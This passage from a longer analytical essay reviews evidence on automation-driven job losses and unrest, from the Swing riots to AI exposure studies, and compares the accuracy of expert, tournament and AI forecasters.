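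Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researchers decide who receives which information. The University of Vienna's *Perceiving AI as a 'job killer' negatively influences attitudes towards democracy* describes experiments in the US and the UK in which people told that AI replaces jobs expressed less trust in democratic institutions. The research appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to Labroots' *AI job fears linked to lower trust in democracy* (2026). The result shows that fear of job losses can affect attitudes before any losses occur, but not how long the effect lasts or whether anyone would act on it. The researchers also see reason to think that telling people the future of AI is still open can counteract the effect.

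People may also worry about AI on behalf of others. In a British experiment in mid-2023, Matthias Haslberger and colleagues had some people do work tasks with generative AI and others without it, then asked them about social policy. Haslberger told the University of St.Gallen that self-interest is a powerful motive but that people considered other things too. The team thinks this could change as AI spreads and it becomes clearer who is losing work.

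A better test would follow the same people as demand for their work changes. *From Aspiration to Disillusion?* (Inglese, 2025) proposes such a test, combining 29 rounds of a British election survey from 2017 to 2024 with monthly job advertisements. Its hypotheses are that people whose prospects AI threatens will come to see society as less fair, move to the left and support parties that challenge the mainstream. That would differ from the usual reaction to robots.

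### Displacement without revolt

The Luddites and the Swing rioters are famous because they rioted, so a fair test also needs cases in which people lost work and stayed calm.

American telephone operators connected calls by hand for decades, until phone companies converted one exchange after another to automatic switching. Frey and colleagues list them with railway telegraphers and dockworkers among the workers who lost their jobs to automation in the 20th century. They argue that there was little resistance to automation because manufacturing was still growing and Americans were getting more education, so most workers could move to better-paid jobs.

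Farming, a much larger case, employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and about 2% in 2000, partly because tractors and other machines took over the work. No equivalent of the Swing riots followed. The large riots in northern cities in the 1960s are arguably an exception, but their connection to farm machinery is remote. Mechanical cotton pickers had put many Black farm workers in the South out of work, and many of their families had moved to those cities, but the riots mostly followed clashes with the police.

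In October 2024, striking dockworkers closed ports on the US East and Gulf coasts for three days, with automation as one of the main issues. Strikes by organised workers may be the most likely form of unrest over AI.

| Case | Who lost work | Other work | Could they vote? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Skilled textile workers in a few districts | Mostly worse paid | Mostly not | Machine-breaking |
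| Swing riots, 1830–32 | Farm labourers, the largest group of workers in most counties | Scarce far from mill towns | No | Over 3,000 incidents |
| US farming, 20th century | Farmers and labourers across the country | Growing cities | Mostly, but Southern states excluded many Black workers until 1965 | Migration, little unrest over machines |
| US telephone operators, 20th century | Mostly women, a small share of the workforce | Plentiful for most | Yes, from 1920 | Little unrest over machines |
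| US robots, 2011–15 | Mainly factory workers without degrees | Often worse paid, or none | Yes | Modest shift to Trump |
| West German robots | Factory workers and young people entering the workforce | More new jobs than lost ones | Yes | Shift to progressive parties |

This is not a random sample, and there is no complete list of the times when machines replaced large numbers of workers, so nobody knows how often unrest follows. Caprettini and Voth call it "a rare event".

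### Which conditions made a difference?

The cases in the table differ in several ways at once, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. Only comparisons within a single case can begin to show that, and they give the most support to the availability of other work. Having other work nearby weakened the effect of threshing machines on unrest around mill towns, and the availability of work also fits the contrast between the United States and West Germany. The evidence that access to land mattered is weaker and comes from one set of riots.

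The importance of speed is mostly conjecture. Caprettini and Voth stress that threshing machines displaced people rapidly, while telephone operators lost their jobs gradually. People may plausibly adapt to a slow change by retiring or retraining. But farmers began adopting threshing machines faster around 1810, twenty years before the riots, so the change was not sudden by modern standards. No one has compared similar places where the same machine arrived at different speeds.

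There is slightly more evidence that geographic concentration contributes to unrest. Denser parishes had more riots, as did those closer to the village where the riots began, which suggests that people are more likely to riot when others nearby are angry too. If so, layoffs at a town's one large employer would be riskier than the same number spread over a whole country. AI layoffs may be less concentrated than factory closures, because offices are in every city, but people can now follow distant protests on their phones.

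In an American Economic Association article, Voth argues that governments need to support the people who lose out, or unrest becomes much more likely. He may be right, but the riots study doesn't test this. England's system of poor relief was already under strain in 1830, and Caprettini and Voth lacked the data to separate anger about poor relief from anger about machines.

The right to vote may give people a peaceful alternative to rioting, and the shift from burning barns to voting for radical parties fits that idea. But Britain in 1830 and the United States in 2016 also differed in almost everything else, including wealth and policing. Unrest can also affect the right to vote. Caprettini and Voth cite research linking the Swing riots to the political reforms that followed.

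The kind of worker also matters, but it is unclear how. Farm labourers had few savings and lived close together. The office workers most exposed to AI have more money and more to lose from a criminal record, but they are better at organising and more likely to vote. The dispute over Turchin's theory is partly about whether graduates with poor prospects are especially dangerous, and none of the automation studies settles that question.

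### A higher average risk does not give a date

The Swing study shows that machines roughly doubled the chance of a riot in a parish during 1830–32. This is an average effect across places, and it would have been little help in forecasting when the riots would start.

In Caprettini and Voth's data, unrest varied far more by year than by place. They found 0.067 riots per parish from 1758 to 1829, or about one a year for every 1,000 parishes. In the Swing years, 1830 to 1832, there were about 100 a year per 1,000. The older newspapers missed many incidents, so the true increase was smaller than a hundredfold. But even if they missed nine out of ten, unrest was about eleven times as frequent in the Swing years, a far larger difference than the one between parishes with and without a machine.

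A forecaster in 1829 with a perfect map of threshing machines could have identified which parishes were at greater risk of riots. But the machines had been there for years, so the forecaster could not have told from the map that the riots would come in 1830. The poor harvest and the news of revolutions in France and Belgium that summer probably had more to do with the timing. Even in the worst years, about three quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot.

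The robot studies are even less suited to predicting timing. Anelli and colleagues compare regions within the same country and the same election, so their method, like the Task Force's matched comparisons, misses most of the effect of a shock that hits every region at once. Their result could help someone guess which regions will move furthest to the radical right, but not in which election the surge will happen.

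## Forecasts of job losses from automation, 2013 to 2026

The studies of threshing machines and robots measure what people did after machines had taken over some of their work. Forecasting unrest caused by AI also requires predicting the job losses. Economists have published estimates for the current generation of technology since 2013, and the best known are now old enough to compare with what happened.

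### How Frey and Osborne arrived at 47%

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of "computerisation". They reached this figure in four steps:

1. They took descriptions of 702 occupations from O*NET, a US government database of the skills and tasks in each job.
2. With a group of machine learning researchers, they labelled 70 of the occupations by hand as automatable or not. An occupation counted as automatable only if machines could do all of its tasks, given enough data. They picked the 70 they felt surest about.
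3. They trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to reproduce the labels from nine O*NET ratings, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion a job needs. The classifier then gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable.
4. They added up the workers in every occupation with a probability above 0.7. These made up 47% of employment, or about 65 million of the 138 million jobs in the data.

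Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 labelled occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. Over 100 random splits, the average AUROC was 0.894. This high score shows only that the group's opinions can be predicted from the nine ratings. Nobody could check the opinions themselves, because the automation they described had not happened yet.

The classifier's estimates also contradicted some of the labels it was trained on. The group had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier gave them a 94% chance of being automatable. Frey and Osborne thought the classifier was probably correcting mistakes in the labels. But these 70 occupations were supposed to be the easy cases, so mistakes among them are a reason to doubt the estimates for the other 632.

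### How an estimate of what machines could do became a forecast

Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines could do over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". They wrote, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." That number would depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. They left out all of these, as well as any new jobs that automation might create.

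Summaries of *The Future of Employment* soon left out these limits. The Oxford Martin School's summary says that about 47% of US employment is "at risk" but gives no time frame. A 2022 article from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics said the study claimed that 47% of jobs were at risk between 2010 and 2030, a more precise period than Frey and Osborne gave.

Readers were not entirely to blame, because Frey and Osborne did make a forecast, although it had no dates. They wrote that their probabilities could serve as a "rough timeline", and they expected computers to replace most transport, office and production workers in a first wave, followed by a slowdown until machines improved at creative and social tasks.

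### Why another method gave 9%

Arntz and colleagues (2016), in *The risk of automation for jobs in OECD countries*, objected that machines replace tasks rather than whole occupations. People with the same job title often do different work, and many jobs in "high-risk" occupations include tasks that are hard to automate.

If an occupation has 100 workers and a 90% probability of being automatable, Frey and Osborne's method puts all 100 in the high-risk group. A task-based method might put only 20 in that group if the other 80 also train colleagues and negotiate with suppliers, which machines can't yet do.

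Arntz and colleagues applied this approach to 21 countries and found that 9% of jobs would be technically automatable within two decades, according to ZEW's *Digitisation Challenges Far Fewer Jobs in the OECD Than Expected*. The OECD later made a task-based estimate of 14% on average and 10% for the United States.

The gap between 47% and 9% therefore comes mostly from how researchers treat differences between workers in the same occupation. Both figures describe what machines could do, so neither is a forecast of job losses. The 9% figure depends on some tasks remaining hard to automate. If AI learns to negotiate with suppliers, the other 80 workers join the high-risk group.

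### What happened to the occupations rated most at risk

The earlier end date of Frey and Osborne's forecast was 2023, when US unemployment was below 4%. The most useful check is the OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), which followed 38 occupations in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. It used the OECD's own task-based ratings of automation risk instead of Frey and Osborne's.

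Employment grew in all 21 countries, and it grew no more slowly in countries with more high-risk jobs. Within countries, though, the risk ratings helped predict job growth, which was 6% in the riskier half of occupations and 18% in the safer half. Six occupations shrank, including sales workers, metal and machinery workers, and a group of clerical workers whose numbers fell by 13.5%. Some ratings were far off. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk rating, but their employment grew faster than that of any other occupation except computing professionals.

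The ratings therefore ranked occupations reasonably well but could not show how many jobs would disappear. The instability models in earlier sections had the same strength and weakness. The test was also easier than it looks, because the OECD published the ratings in 2018, when most of the period was over.

Slower growth in high-risk occupations doesn't show that new technology was the cause either, since some of them may have been declining for decades. The Bureau of Labor Statistics article compared growth since 2008 with growth from 1999 to 2009 in occupations that writers on automation often cite, and found little sign that job losses had sped up. It also found that writers sometimes exaggerated the number of jobs involved. Some counted three million American drivers as vulnerable to self-driving trucks, but only 1.7 million drove heavy trucks, and not all of those worked on long highway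 routes.

In 2012, 74% of low-educated workers were in the half of occupations most at risk of automation, compared with 13% of highly educated workers, but the employment rate of low-educated people still kept pace with everyone else's. The OECD attributes this mainly to a fall in their numbers, as older workers retired and younger people stayed in education longer. The number of graduates has been rising, so they may not have the same protection if AI reduces demand for office work.

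Frey and Osborne's 2013 ranking has held up worst for the jobs most relevant to today's AI. They gave construction labourers an 88% risk of automation and computer programmers 48%, and they expected low-paid work to go first. Scores based on language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, nearly reverse this order, with computing among the most exposed fields and construction among the least. The 2013 ranking would therefore have misled a forecaster about which workers AI would anger first. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, finds that the older measures are barely related to the newer ones, which he thinks "raises doubts about the entire research area".

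### Amodei's warning and McCrory's finding

In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the news site Axios that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. That period ends in May 2030, so the forecast is still open.

Amodei's warning is easier to score than Frey and Osborne's estimate because it has a deadline and a range for unemployment. But it gives no probability, only "could", and "entry-level white-collar job" has no standard definition. The job losses could also happen without the rise in unemployment, if young people who can't get office jobs find other work. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. Reaching even 10%, about the peak after the 2008 financial crisis, would take roughly 10 million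 more unemployed people.

Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* how Amodei has since changed emphasis more than once. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May he suggested that if AI did 90% of a job, people would do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. In June he said that lasting job losses might be an intrinsic property of the technology. Having several versions of a forecast makes it easier to claim success later, as with Turchin's 2010 forecast.

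Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, gave a much calmer assessment in July 2026, writing that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market" so far. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there was about one job opening for each unemployed person, and the employment rate for people of prime working age was near its highest in decades. Unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people use Claude to automate. McCrory attributes this to AI's very uneven abilities. There is no O*NET occupation in which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs someone to direct it and catch its mistakes.

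The *Fortune* headline that called Amodei wrong is premature, since his forecast has more than three years left to run. McCrory does not expect unemployment to be noticeably higher by July 2027, "at least not because of AI". That qualification makes his forecast hard to disprove, because economists would argue about the cause of any rise. Both men could be right if large job losses begin in 2028.

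Unemployment figures may also fail to show a drop in junior hiring. If a firm stops hiring juniors, nobody loses a job, and the people it would have hired may take other work or stay in education. Researchers have to look at hiring and employment by age to detect the drop.

### Are young workers already losing out?

The most closely watched evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider, to compare workers of the same age in jobs with more and less exposure to AI. The study found a 16% relative fall in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers stayed stable. The fall was concentrated in jobs where AI does the work instead of helping a person do it. It remained when the researchers left out technology firms and jobs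 that people can do from home.

In an August 2026 revision using data to June, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the gap at 19% and report that it has widened steadily. Like McCrory, they find no evidence of widespread job losses across the economy.

The 19% gap is measured relative to other young workers, so it does not mean that 19% of these young workers lost their jobs. The gap would be the same if employment fell by 11% in exposed jobs and grew by 10% in less exposed ones, or if it stayed flat in exposed jobs and grew by 23% in the others. In the first case young people have lost opportunities, but in the second they may mostly have gone into less exposed jobs instead.

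Critics doubt that AI caused the gap. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used unemployment benefit records to estimate each occupation's risk of unemployment. The risk began to rise in AI-exposed occupations in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November, and levelled off afterwards. The risk also followed interest rates, which the Federal Reserve was raising quickly. In a model without interest rates, exposure to AI seemed to have a large effect after ChatGPT's launch, but the effect was no longer significant once they added interest rates.

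Benefit records miss most new graduates because they often can't claim benefits, so Frank and colleagues also studied more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles. People who graduated in 2021 or later were less likely than earlier graduates to start in exposed jobs, and this gap too opened before ChatGPT. Graduates whose courses had covered more of the skills that language models affect found work faster after ChatGPT's launch, the opposite of what we would expect if language models were simply replacing workers.

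In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that interest rates affect employment in general but do not explain why entry-level workers suffered disproportionately. The gap kept growing even as the Federal Reserve cut rates several times between September 2024 and the end of 2025, which gives them some support. The two accounts may also describe different periods, since the LinkedIn data stop in December 2024. Higher interest rates could have started the decline and AI could have continued it.

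In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) studied the summer of 2026, which they thought might be the first in which workplaces used AI widely enough for an effect to show. Unemployment among recent graduates did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate almost two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

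These results can be consistent with the payroll data. If graduates who would once have become programmers take other jobs, employment in exposed occupations falls while graduate unemployment barely changes. That would still be a loss for people who had trained for better jobs, and possibly the kind of disappointment Turchin considers dangerous, but unemployment would be far lower than Amodei described.

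Evidence from other countries is more limited and mostly reassuring. Frank and colleagues cite a second round of Danish research, which found that nearly everyone used chatbots in workplaces that encouraged them, with no measurable effect on earnings. In South Korea, one measure of AI exposure is associated with higher employment, according to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025). By contrast, Schaal cites an American study of job postings in which firms that adopted AI cut their early-career hiring by 22% from 2023.

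The evidence for an effect on young Americans in exposed jobs is fairly good, although the size and cause of the effect are uncertain. There is no good evidence yet of large job losses across any whole economy.

### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Company announcements seem to give a more direct count of job losses. Goldman Sachs found 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to *Fortune*'s *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, or 0.3% of the roughly 1.7 million people whom American employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. The same article reports Goldman's estimate that construction employment linked to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

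The attributions are weak evidence in any case. The count could be too high, because an executive who hired too many people during the pandemic may prefer to tell investors that AI has made the company more efficient. Frank and colleagues call this "AI washing". The count could also be too low, because companies don't issue a press release when they leave a vacancy unfilled, and some may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. A sudden rise in the count would show that companies had started to talk differently about layoffs, but would not by itself show that AI was causing more of them.

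Payroll data are a better source for forecasters. *'It's not going away'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Brynjolfsson and ADP are building a live dashboard of entry-level employment, which could show within months whether forecasts were right.

### Why an exposure score is not a forecast

Most of this research depends on exposure scores, which estimate how much of each job AI could affect. The most widely used scores come from an OpenAI-led 2023 paper by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues. They counted a task as exposed if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. By that definition, 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half.

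The same score is compatible with very different outcomes, though newspapers can easily turn such figures into predictions of job losses. In this invented example, 100 people in the same job spend 40% of their time on exposed tasks.

| | Slow change | Fast change |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs at the start | 100 | 100 |
| AI saves time on exposed tasks | Half the time, at half of employers: 90 | 90% of the time, at every employer: 64 |
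| Lower prices raise demand | By 10%: 99 | No rise: 64 |
| New tasks, such as checking AI's work | 5% more hours: 104 | None: 64 |

The exposure score is 40% in both columns, but employment rises by 4% in one and falls by 36% in the other. If wages fall, employers may keep people they would otherwise have replaced, so workers would lose income rather than jobs. So far, Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employers have mostly adjusted headcount rather than pay.

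The scores also depend on which AI model does the rating. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that repeated the 2023 method with three newer AI models as raters. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and the models disagreed most about supervisors and about jobs that mix mental and physical work. The ranking of jobs seems steadier than the scores. Schaal used AI models with a quite different set of questions and still got a correlation of 0.72 with the 2023 scores.

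Even a good ranking by AI exposure may capture something other than AI. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) found that workers with higher exposure to generative AI were more likely to report using it, but the exposure score also partly reflected how much they used other digital tools. A slump in office work for any reason would hit many of the same people, making it harder to distinguish AI's effect from that of other causes, such as interest rates.

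Lund and colleagues cite research in which no single score predicted unemployment risk well, but five scores together explained about 30% of the variation between occupations. They call the 2023 scores "signals, not forecasts" and worry that policy reports keep using them without their authors' warnings. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) likewise argues that researchers should have to show that a score is valid before anyone relies on it.

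### Labour forecasts that someone could score

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026) comes closer to a proper forecast because it gives a number and a date for every major group of occupations. It projects that total US employment will grow by 3.1%, from 170.0 million in 2024 to 175.2 million in 2034. Office and administrative support, which Frey and Osborne expected computers to replace in the first wave of automation, is projected to shrink by only 3.9%, or about 762,000 jobs. Frey and Osborne complained that such projections assume normal technological progress. If so, the projections are a useful baseline, and anyone who expects AI to be different should have to produce more accurate forecasts.

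The projections have no probabilities, however, and take ten years to check. *Position* (Lee, 2026), a paper for machine learning researchers, proposes competitions in which teams use the same data to forecast wages, AI adoption and employment by occupation. Labour specialists would choose the questions, and the organisers would score the forecasts as outcomes became known, using measures such as the Brier score. They would also report results separately by occupation, region and group, since a forecast can be right about the average and miss heavy losses among a few groups.

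The VIEWS team has done much the same for armed conflict, but labour markets suit this approach better because new data come out every month. Statistical agencies revise their figures repeatedly, so the organisers would have to decide in advance which version counts. A harder problem is that outcomes involving AI are linked, so forecasts for clerks, programmers and translators could fail together if AI improves faster than expected.

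### Why a calm labour market doesn't settle the question

The unemployment rate hardly changed between ChatGPT's release and late 2026, so anyone who expected ChatGPT to cause mass unemployment within three years was wrong. AI improved enormously over the same period, which suggests that new abilities take time to affect employment.

But this evidence comes from the AI systems employers were using at the time, and those systems are changing quickly. Frank and colleagues cite research showing that the length of task AI can complete with 50% reliability has doubled about every three months since 2024, or grown about sixteenfold a year. The payroll data end in June 2026, so they come from workplaces using tools that are already out of date, and many employers had barely begun to reorganise around those tools.

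The effect of better AI on employment may also be sudden. McCrory attributes the calm to people still doing the tasks AI can't. As long as they do, automating more of a job can make the remaining human work more valuable. Suppose AI does 90% of a job and each worker becomes ten times as productive. Employment holds up if customers want ten times as much. At 99%, they would have to want a hundred times as much, and at 100% no amount of extra demand requires a human worker. We would therefore expect a long period of stable employment whether AI is about to take over the last tasks or never will.

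A no-change forecast for employment has been hard to beat since 2013, as it is for armed conflict. In both cases, though, it can't predict the first year of a change.

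## Expert judgement, forecasting tournaments and AI forecasters

A model fitted to past data is little help in forecasting a shock that has never happened before. The main alternative is the judgement of well-informed people, who can at least think about what is new. Researchers have scored people's judgements about world politics since the 1980s, and they now score AI systems on the same kinds of question.

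### Tetlock's study of political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying experts because highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, as Harford recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026). Over about two decades, he collected some 82,000 probability estimates from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. They typically estimated the chances that something would increase, decrease or stay the same over the next one to five years. Tetlock published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

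Experts struggled to forecast better than people from other fields. They also had trouble beating the base rate when forecasting changes of leader, policy changes and economic indicators, and statistical models that extended recent trends did better still. The experts had some skill, but it shrank for events further in the future. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) reject the claim, often made in popular accounts, that the experts did no better than chimpanzees throwing darts.

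The better forecasters differed from the rest in how they reasoned. Tetlock called those who explain most things with one big theory "hedgehogs", and those who combine many ideas and readily change their minds "foxes". Foxes were more accurate and better calibrated. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own field, perhaps because they knew enough to find support for whatever their theory implied. When they were wrong, they often said that the event they had predicted had nearly happened or would still come.

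Tetlock's results are a reason to be wary of forecasts based on a single theory of history, such as Turchin's. The comparison is a little unfair, because Tetlock scored people's opinions, whereas Turchin uses equations, and simple equations beat the experts in Tetlock's study. But Turchin still had to use judgement to choose the inputs and to decide afterwards whether the forecast had come true. The success of his 2010 forecast doesn't settle whether his approach is reliable, because hedgehogs make more extreme predictions than foxes. They are occasionally right about something dramatic that others missed, but they also raise more false alarms. A fox would treat the Political Stress Indicator as one input among several, much as VIEWS combines many small models of conflict.

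### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, the agency that funded EMBERS, ran a tournament from 2011 to 2015 in which five research teams competed to forecast world events. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner report that the project beat the tournament's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second. IARPA then dropped the other teams.

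The project improved its forecasts in four ways:

1. It selected the most accurate 2% of its volunteers each year and called them superforecasters. About 70% of them stayed at that level the following year, so their results were not mainly luck.
2. It gave some volunteers about an hour of training, for example in starting from a base rate. This improved accuracy by roughly 10%.
3. It put some volunteers in teams, where they shared information and criticised each other's reasoning. Teams were 23% more accurate than people working alone.
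4. It averaged the forecasts, gave more weight to people with better records, and then moved the result away from 50%.

For example, suppose three people give a coup a 60%, 70% and 80% chance, and the third has the best record and counts double. The weighted average is (60 + 70 + 80 + 80) / 4, or 72.5%. If each has a different reason for thinking the coup likely, the reasons together justify more confidence than any one of them. One way to allow for this is to square the odds. Odds of 0.725 to 0.275 are about 2.6 to 1, and squaring them gives about 7 to 1, or 87%. However, if all three relied on the same newspaper article, squaring the odds would only make the combined forecast overconfident.

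Most of the tournament's questions closed within a year, so the project demonstrated its advantage over that period. That evidence would apply to a question about strikes next spring, but not to one about whether AI will have destabilised a country by 2045.

### Evidence from longer forecasts

Very few people have scored forecasts beyond five years. Tetlock asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 people in 1997 which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast border changes and successful secessions. The last forecasts came due in 2022.

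| | New nuclear powers | Border changes and secessions |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that changed within 25 years | 5 of 42 | 9 of 40 |
| Specialists' average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.034 | 0.097 |
| Other forecasters' average Brier score | 0.057 | 0.092 |

Specialists in nuclear weapons were clearly better than the others at forecasting which countries would be nuclear powers. But specialists had no advantage in forecasting secession, which is closer to instability onsets. Both groups still beat a forecast based on the true rate of border change, which nobody could have known in advance, so even 25-year forecasts can contain some information.

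That is encouraging, but only nine people counted as border specialists. Tetlock and colleagues also chose slow-moving outcomes to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and AI has been changing much faster than national borders.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts about AI itself have a poor record. Between June and October 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and specialists about threats to humanity and about progress in several technologies. Of its 172 questions, 38 had known answers by mid-2025, according to *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of them asked when AI would reach particular scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned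 to what actually happened:

| Test | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and the superforecasters were further off. A 2.3% forecast for something that happens has a Brier error of 0.95, close to the maximum of 1. But all four results depended on how fast language models improved, so the forecasting errors more likely reflect one large mistake than four separate ones.

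The forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen made with renewable electricity, so they were not simply too cautious about technology in general. Superforecasters expected the hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and specialists expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals did not beat either a no-change forecast or a simple extension of the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change forecast, but it did not beat the trend extension. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

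The tournament's organisers also hoped to learn whose long-term views to trust. They found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. A good record on short-term questions is therefore little reason to trust someone's long-term forecasts.

Forecasters still underestimate AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Claude and a mathematician at Anthropic proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

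Since 2022, AI has improved faster than superforecasters expected, so it would be reasonable to expect faster progress than they do. But the same adjustment doesn't carry over to forecasts of job losses, because US unemployment has hardly changed over that period.

### What expert panels expect for jobs and politics

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public about AI's effects on the economy. The institute's summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, reports that most economists expected large advances in AI by 2030 but no great departure from economic trends. They expected companies to adopt AI slowly, as happened with electricity and personal computers.

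The economists gave a 14% chance to "rapid progress", in which AI by 2030 outperforms everyone at many tasks and can run a company as well as a competent chief executive. In that scenario, their median forecast was that labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the decline, equivalent to 10 million jobs, to AI. Their 80% range for 2050 was wide, from 45.5% to 61%.

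Even with rapid progress, the economists expected unemployment of only 6%, far below the 10–20% in Amodei's warning. People who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed, so someone who watched only the unemployment rate could miss much of the change these economists describe.

Professional forecasters also disagree about how quickly AI will reduce employment. The forecasting website Metaculus collects their employment predictions. In *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, Ľuboš Saloky forecasts that employment will be about 11% lower by 2035, including the effect of discouraged workers leaving the labour force. Patrick Molgaard thinks job losses may come more slowly than AI's abilities suggest. The number of photographic process workers took five years to fall by half, even after digital cameras had made their work effectively obsolete.

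The best source on politics is the institute's regular survey of AI specialists, superforecasters and the public, introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The ninth round took place in May and June 2026. The institute's report on that round, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covers catastrophes, cybercrime and democratic decline, but doesn't forecast protests or riots.

In the closest result, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. When experts don't assume rapid progress, their median forecast is about the same number of authoritarian countries as today. A rapid slide into authoritarian rule would count as an instability onset, but it could happen without riots.

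Nobody will be able to score the 25% forecast for years, or ever if AI progress is not rapid. The outcome also depends on the Economist Intelligence Unit's ratings of each country, much as the Task Force model depends on Polity's.

### AI systems as forecasters

Language models can make forecasts more cheaply and quickly than people. A team of superforecasters may take weeks to answer a question and charge thousands of dollars, while an AI system can answer thousands of questions in a day. The best systems combine a language model with other steps. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models.

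ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, tests these systems on events that have not happened yet. Some of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a program generates the rest from data on share prices, economic indicators, armed conflict and other subjects. In July 2026 the institute announced that *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cassi's system had the best score of any AI, and its score and those of systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' score.

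The institute had predicted this by extending the trend in AI scores. Its earlier post, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, projected overall parity for November 2026, with a plausible range of January 2026 to November 2027. The result came a few months before November 2026. A simple trend line therefore did much better here than the superforecasters had done on AI progress in 2022.

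Good Judgment, which employs many superforecasters, disputes the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it points out that the superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024. The institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty, but agrees that the comparison gets less reliable with time. It planned a new round with human forecasters for autumn 2026.

Metaculus avoids this problem by having professionals and AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems. A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

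| Season | AI team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The latest difference is far too small to show which team forecasts better. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system, but AI systems took four of the top ten places, up from one the season before. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in a separate Metaculus contest open to everyone. De Neufville works with one of the companies whose systems compete, but had argued a year earlier that language models could not match the best humans.

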